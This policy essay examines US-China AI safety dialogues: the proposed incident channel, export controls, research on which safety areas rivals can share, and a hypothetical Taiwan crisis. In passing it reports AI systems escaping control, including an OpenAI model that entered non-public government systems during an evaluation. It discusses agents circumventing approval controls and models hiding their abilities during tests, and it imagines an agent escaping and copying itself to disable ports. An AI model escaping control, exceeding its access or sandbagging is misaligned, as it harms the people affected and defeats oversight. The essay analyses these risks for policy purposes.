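It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said in September that they would meet again in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. By 17 November, the day before the summit opened, the two governments had not announced a date for the AI exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI during a conversation of about an hour on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on Bessent's account of the trip, mentions no separate session. The governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

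Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which is the main reported result. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first version of the rule but might obey the second if a general had ordered the attack.

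Both versions go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a cabinet member's television interview is a weaker basis for a commitment than the 2024 statement, which appeared in both governments' written accounts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

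BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, adds that the presidents agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. These guardrails may be only the military pledge. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the assembled leaders he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with security risks together.

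### A warning channel without rules

Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, what they had to report or what should happen after an alert. Rivals have agreed on more detailed warning rules before. Under their 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and is sent through permanently staffed centres.

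It matters who staffs the channel, because a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Bessent has led the US work on the AI channel, but his department, the Treasury, is an odd place to receive urgent news of a cyberattack. According to Huxiu, China had not made clear which part of its government would be responsible for the line.

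AI incidents are harder to define than missile launches. Huxiu cites a British research group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. Officials would soon ignore a channel that carried all of them. The American proposal limited alerts to serious threats to national security, but Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides which threats are serious. China wants the rules to be reciprocal and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

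Two recent cases show how hard it would be to decide whether to alert the other country. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have wanted to know immediately, because the intrusion could have looked like American espionage. The cargo ship case is harder, because the error was in an American intelligence report. An alert would have told China that American forces had nearly boarded one of its ships and that they relied on a faulty chatbot.

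The response to an alert is just as uncertain. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A text on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing describes the same danger in cyber incidents involving AI. A government might also hesitate to send a warning because doing so would reveal a weakness. For example, if an American model had escaped through a flaw in widely used software, telling China about the flaw would help China protect its own computers but could also help it attack others. The governments have announced no rule about how the recipient may use such information.

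Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of negotiating detailed disclosure rules first, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This would let the channel open sooner, but each government could withhold information about the incidents that embarrassed it most.

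### What the unofficial dialogues contributed

Scientists and former officials discussed these problems for years before Bessent took them up. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-foreign minister. The participants discussed limits on military AI and later worked on a shared glossary. The Financial Times reported that employees of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, with their governments' knowledge.

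The best-known meetings between scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. They have brought together leading Western researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Chinese ones, such as Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its makers.

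Some of the Chinese participants have access to their government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing statement, has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. Such access could plausibly let the dialogues influence policy in the way Peter Haas described, but their effect on official positions is hard to trace. The Brookings and Tsinghua groups had discussed military AI for five years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, yet the US government had reached the same position on its own in 2022. The incident channel also appears to have originated with officials, since American negotiators proposed it. The unofficial meetings probably helped modestly by making the subject more familiar to both governments.

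### Chips, copying and export controls

The talks on AI have run alongside disputes about who may use it. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York session, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. China responded to the charge but still attended the session. Before the talks, Chinese state media and commentators had argued that Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

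On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Nvidia is the main American supplier of these chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned abruptly in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the affair. In the interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

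The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda in September. This was an attempt to keep such disputes separate from the talks, and so far it has worked, since neither the accusations nor the new restrictions stopped the presidents from meeting. But trade officials run the AI talks, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless it is extended. If the truce collapses, Beijing could easily suspend the AI talks along with the rest of the trade talks, as it suspended talks on climate and drugs in 2022.

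On 16 October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts published papers and technology already released as open source, and it does not cover using a model through a website or programming interface. American specialists could therefore still query many Chinese models from abroad, but sending them an unreleased model to examine on their own computers might require an export licence.

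## What can AI risk channels realistically expect?

The United States and China could warn each other of AI incidents, exchange methods for testing models, and do safety research together. None of these requires strategic trust. American and Russian engineers did joint research on warhead safety while each government kept large forces ready to strike the other.

| | Trust it needs | What it could yield | What would probably end it |
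|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Enough belief in the sender to check the message | A few hours' notice, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Silence in a crisis, or suspension as punishment for something else |
| Exchange of testing methods | Confidence that the other side will not use a test mainly to build what it measures | Better tests, and a sense of how seriously the other side takes a danger | A leak scandal, or an attempt to trade safety work for chips |
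| Joint safety research | Participant trust, and permission from both security services | Tacit knowledge of how safeguards fail | Spying charges, visa refusals or export licences |

Warnings need the least trust because a false one does little harm if the recipient checks it before acting. The rule for opening a sensitive site also applies to warnings. If early notice of a real accident does nine times as much good as investigating a false alarm does harm, a government should investigate any alert that has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true.

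Even so, governments have often failed to use the lines they already have. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Calls on the separate line between the two defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, and an AI system spreading through computer networks could do most of its damage in that time.

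### What researchers think rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. A partner might also use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then assesses how far each risk applies to four areas of research.

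| Area | Example | A main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit themselves | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or software for safety experiments | A partner diverts or tampers with them | Harder |
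| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability can also improve it | Harder |

Verification is a safer area for cooperation because it can be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because a good test measures the most a model can do, and the methods used to find that limit can also improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

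This ranking puts the testing methods that Bessent hopes to exchange in one of the harder areas, but the risk varies a lot within that area. A shared test for false or biased answers reveals very little, while a joint test of an unreleased model may require access to the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues did not study benefits, so an area they rate as easier may not be the most useful.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agree. They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation each discussed, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI rules run by Georgetown University. Two of the researchers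 then independently rated agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

Agreement was strong on the need to make systems reliable and tell users how they work, but only moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. A Chinese state think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as content security, along with gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was whether a model made a weapon easier to build than an internet search would. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and run quite different tests.

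Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss how to test for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. They wanted to leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies and to reserve newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI, for Track 2 meetings.

The study has no measure of how consistently different readers labelled the same passage, and the public documents it uses may not reflect what officials really think. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded before the study appeared.

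Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked people with experience of such talks about some of the same topics for *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, published shortly before the September summit. Seven former US officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work rated twelve topics for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The Track 2 and AI safety group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

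Kimmel found most of the respondents through professional contacts, and thirteen people cannot represent either profession. The gap is still believable because the former officials had watched earlier talks with China fail. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, chemical, biological and nuclear threats from non-state actors ranked near the top, and neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons.

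### A permissive action link for AI

RAND compares safety cooperation on AI with the American decision in the 1960s to tell Moscow about permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. The United States might again want to make a rival's technology safer in its own interest. Nobody has built a single device that would do the same job for AI, so the comparison is useful only if it helps identify specific methods worth sharing.

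The closest equivalent is a control that stops an AI agent from taking actions such as firing a weapon or shutting down part of a power grid until a named person approves. Like the early nuclear locks, it is simple enough for a rival's engineers to build from a description. Unlike a warhead, though, a capable AI agent might find a flaw in the software that is supposed to restrain it, and a person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Making the control work therefore takes monitoring and testing, which are much harder to explain in a speech.

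Ding's distinction between simple and complex nuclear technology helps sort the methods by how much contact they require. Governments and companies can publish a form for reporting incidents, a list of dangers to test for, or a design for keeping a model off the internet during testing, and engineers elsewhere can use these without further help. Those engineers need close contact to learn why a monitor misses a particular kind of deception, or how to tell a real warning from a false one on a particular model.

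Those questions can reveal capabilities on both sides. An engineer who asks how to detect a model that hides its abilities during a test may be admitting that her own model does this. A full answer may reveal what the other country's best model can do. The Russian and American engineers who tested monitoring equipment in a mock warhead store faced a similar problem. The closest equivalent to that store for AI is a model that anyone can download. Specialists in both countries could run the same safety test on it separately, compare results and work out why they differ, without showing each other an unreleased system.

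RAND also points out that many safety techniques have other uses. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology equally well. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips.

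Even a device designed only for safety can increase danger if it makes people bolder. According to RAND, American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had permissive action links. Similarly, a general might use an AI system in a weapon before it is reliable enough because it has become easier to control.

RAND favours less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. These reduce leakage, but they bring together policy specialists instead of the engineers whose relationships RAND considers important for later cooperation. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would accept a little leakage. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible, but officials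 will rarely have such precise figures, and companies have reasons to dispute them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Government laboratories held most of the knowledge about warhead safety, so a government that wanted to share it could send its own scientists. In AI, private companies hold much of the knowledge. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model. The government soon lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but cooperation may still need the consent of both a company and the government, and either could withdraw it.

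Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. A thief who steals a model leaves the original in place, and police who find one copy cannot know how many others exist. Deleting that copy therefore doesn't guarantee that the danger is gone, as diluting bomb-grade uranium does. But a fix for a software flaw is just as easy to copy, so one useful exchange could protect computers in both countries within hours.

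Rapid change is a serious problem for any programme that needs years to build relationships. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories took about two years to get from their first workshops to a demonstration of nuclear security equipment. A fence that suited a site in 1998 could still be useful ten years later. In AI, Anthropic released Fable 5 only two months after announcing Mythos. Partners who spend two years agreeing on a test may find that it no longer measures anything important. They would do better to agree on how to revise tests quickly, and to keep the same people in contact while the technology changes.

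Unlike Russia in the 1990s, China does not need aid, so Washington cannot buy access to Chinese laboratories by paying their scientists' salaries. This makes deep cooperation less likely, but it avoids the donor–recipient relationship that Russian officials came to resent. China also has research and regulatory experience to offer. A column in Jewish World Review, citing the research group Concordia AI, says that China's monthly output of papers on advanced AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the start of 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which American officials could learn from.

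AI resembles biology more closely than nuclear engineering because models are easy to copy and safety research can have harmful uses. Joint AI safety work could therefore draw accusations like those Russia made about Pentagon-funded laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. If an American military or intelligence agency paid for the work, Chinese officials could easily describe it as spying, and some would believe it.

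### What supporters expect and critics fear

Supporters do not usually promise that AI talks will create strategic trust. Sheehan calls such trust unrealistic and unnecessary. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and tells the other what it is learning. An American official could not take a Chinese promise on faith, but a detailed conversation might show whether the Chinese side had thought seriously about a danger. The official could then gain confidence in China's understanding of the risk without having to judge its intentions.

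Participants in AI risk channels can reasonably expect to learn about the other side's policies, because the Track 1.5 nuclear meetings persuaded American participants that China's no-first-use policy was genuine. But such knowledge can go out of date, as the Chinese experts' assurances about the size of China's arsenal did.

Other supporters emphasise the use of these channels in emergencies. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, presents hotlines as one layer of defence when prevention fails. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The calls between Moon and General Frolov during the Kosovo war support this, although the two men had already worked together for years.

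Shared vocabulary is a more modest aim. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would first agree on common definitions, then move on to routine exchanges, notification rules and reviews after incidents. They model it on the military agreement on maritime safety, which they cite as proof that regular, narrow talks can last. Yet China cancelled those talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them for about 20 months. The agreement survived, but it was of little use when the two militaries might have needed it.

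The evidence supports some of the critics' fears better than others. Leakage is a real danger in joint research and in tests of advanced capabilities, but it is a weak objection to an incident form that anyone could read online. Critics can also argue, as RAND acknowledges, that even a lead of a few months might be valuable if AI progress speeds up.

A second objection is that talks may replace action. Kimmel reports the view that China benefits from long negotiations because they delay changes to the status quo. Both governments may also want to look responsible without accepting new restraints. That risk would be a good reason to reject talks that required the United States to postpone its own safety rules or export controls. Sheehan's parallel approach avoids this problem because neither government has to wait for the other, though politicians might still use dialogue as an excuse not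 to act.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack for commercial secrets to help their own companies. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The language used in AI talks can also mislead, since Chinese officials who call for "secure and controllable" systems may mean protecting users or protecting China from foreign technology. So could a polished presentation on AI testing, as the Soviet presentation on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak did.

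The record best supports the fear that a rival will use cooperation as bargaining leverage. China suspended joint work on drugs in 2022 and gained a concession for resuming it. This would be easier to repeat with the AI talks because they are part of a trade negotiation. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect American chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations.

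Each side can suspect the other of using safety for advantage. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Some Chinese officials suspect that "AI safety" is another name for holding China back. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore keep chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips. If a government treats the channel as useful to itself and refuses to make concessions for it, the other has less reason to threaten to close it.

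### An alert during a Taiwan crisis

A hypothetical case shows what a warning could and could not do. Suppose China is holding large exercises around Taiwan and American warships are approaching. An AI agent being tested at an American company escapes through a flaw in widely used software and copies itself to computers around the world. Some of those computers control ports in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, and the cranes stop working.

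The company would probably notice first, but it might not know where the copies had gone. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American side of a channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models with leading companies. They suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, for the Chinese side. In this example, the company would tell the Center, and the State Department would send the alert.

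Several parties might object to sending the alert or delay it. An American intelligence agency might object that it would reveal a software flaw the agency wanted to use. Military officers might be happy to see the ports stop. The company's lawyers might want to know more before admitting responsibility. If nobody had settled these questions beforehand, the argument could last longer than the agent needed to reach the next port.

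Chinese officials would have good reasons to doubt the message. American software has disabled ports that China's navy might need, at a moment that suits Washington. A government that had attacked on purpose might also call the attack an accident. If the alert includes a program to remove the agent, that program could be a second attack. And if the Chinese reply with a list of affected ports, they tell the Americans where ships cannot load.

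Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the probability that the event is an accident at 0.30. They think the United States would send such an alert with probability 0.90 after an accident and 0.60 after an attack, as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, the alert raises their probability of an accident only to 0.39. Now suppose the alert includes evidence that Chinese engineers can check themselves, and they think the United States would send an alert with such evidence with probability 0.90 after an accident but only 0.10 after an attack. Their probability of an accident then rises from 0.30 to 0.79.

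The evidence could include technical details that let the engineers find the agent on their own computers and see whether it had chosen military targets or spread at random. If the agent had also shut down ports in Los Angeles and Rotterdam, Chinese officials could check with the Dutch. The company could also show its test records, provided it had published a "hash" of them each day before the crisis. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing the file changes the string, so the Chinese could confirm that nobody had rewritten the records after the escape. A government planning an attack could still have faked the records, but it would have had to start much earlier.

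AI risk channels could realistically aim to persuade Chinese commanders to wait a few hours before retaliating while engineers check whether an AI system failed. That delay could matter because retaliation may bring more AI systems into use and create more chances for one to fail, as Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* explains. The channels would not settle the dispute over Taiwan or prove that Washington meant well.

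The case would be harder if criminals had altered a freely available Chinese model and used it against Taiwan's power grid. Beijing might know nothing about the attack, and Washington might take its silence as a sign of guilt. Karson and Koh would leave clearly hostile acts by governments to other channels. But in a crisis, the two sides may disagree about whether a government is responsible. They should therefore use the channel to share facts about what a system is doing before either side decides who is to blame.

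### Arrangements that do not rely on trust

Reporting thresholds should depend on facts that an official can establish quickly. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This would keep most of the hundreds of monthly cases off the line, but officials could still argue about what is urgent. A clearer rule might require an alert within six hours whenever a company or agency finds that its model has entered the other country's computers without permission and is still active. The governments would also need to exempt their own spying. That exemption is unattractive, but neither government would report its spying, so without it they would break the agreement almost immediately.

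Both governments should also decide in advance who can send an alert, so that an agency with a reason to object cannot hold it up. Each should name technical contacts and deputies who are on duty at all hours and have met their counterparts. Keeping the same people in place helped American work with the Russian navy. Security officials should take part from the start, because leaving out Russia's FSB made it more suspicious and harder to work with later.

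Regular tests would show whether the line works and whether anyone answers. A weekly message and an occasional exercise based on an invented accident would be enough. Karson and Koh also recommend routine, non-emergency use. If one side stopped answering the tests, the other would at least find out before a crisis. Tests cannot force a leader to allow a reply during a crisis, but they remove the excuse that no one knew the procedure.

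In exchanges on testing, claims that the other side can check are more useful than presentations. Each side could publish a method, run it on the same freely available model and let the other repeat the work, instead of saying that it tests models carefully. MacCarthy and Schonander add that both delegations need technical experts as well as senior officials. In Geneva in 2024, American specialists met Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade and politics.

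A written promise to keep the incident line open even when other talks stop may be the best way to prevent either side from using it as leverage. The promise should not expire on a fixed date, because renewal gives each side a chance to make demands, as happened in the 2012 dispute over the CTR agreement. Either government could still break the promise, but warnings take little effort to continue, and Russia said it would keep giving notice of missile launches even after it suspended its participation in New START.
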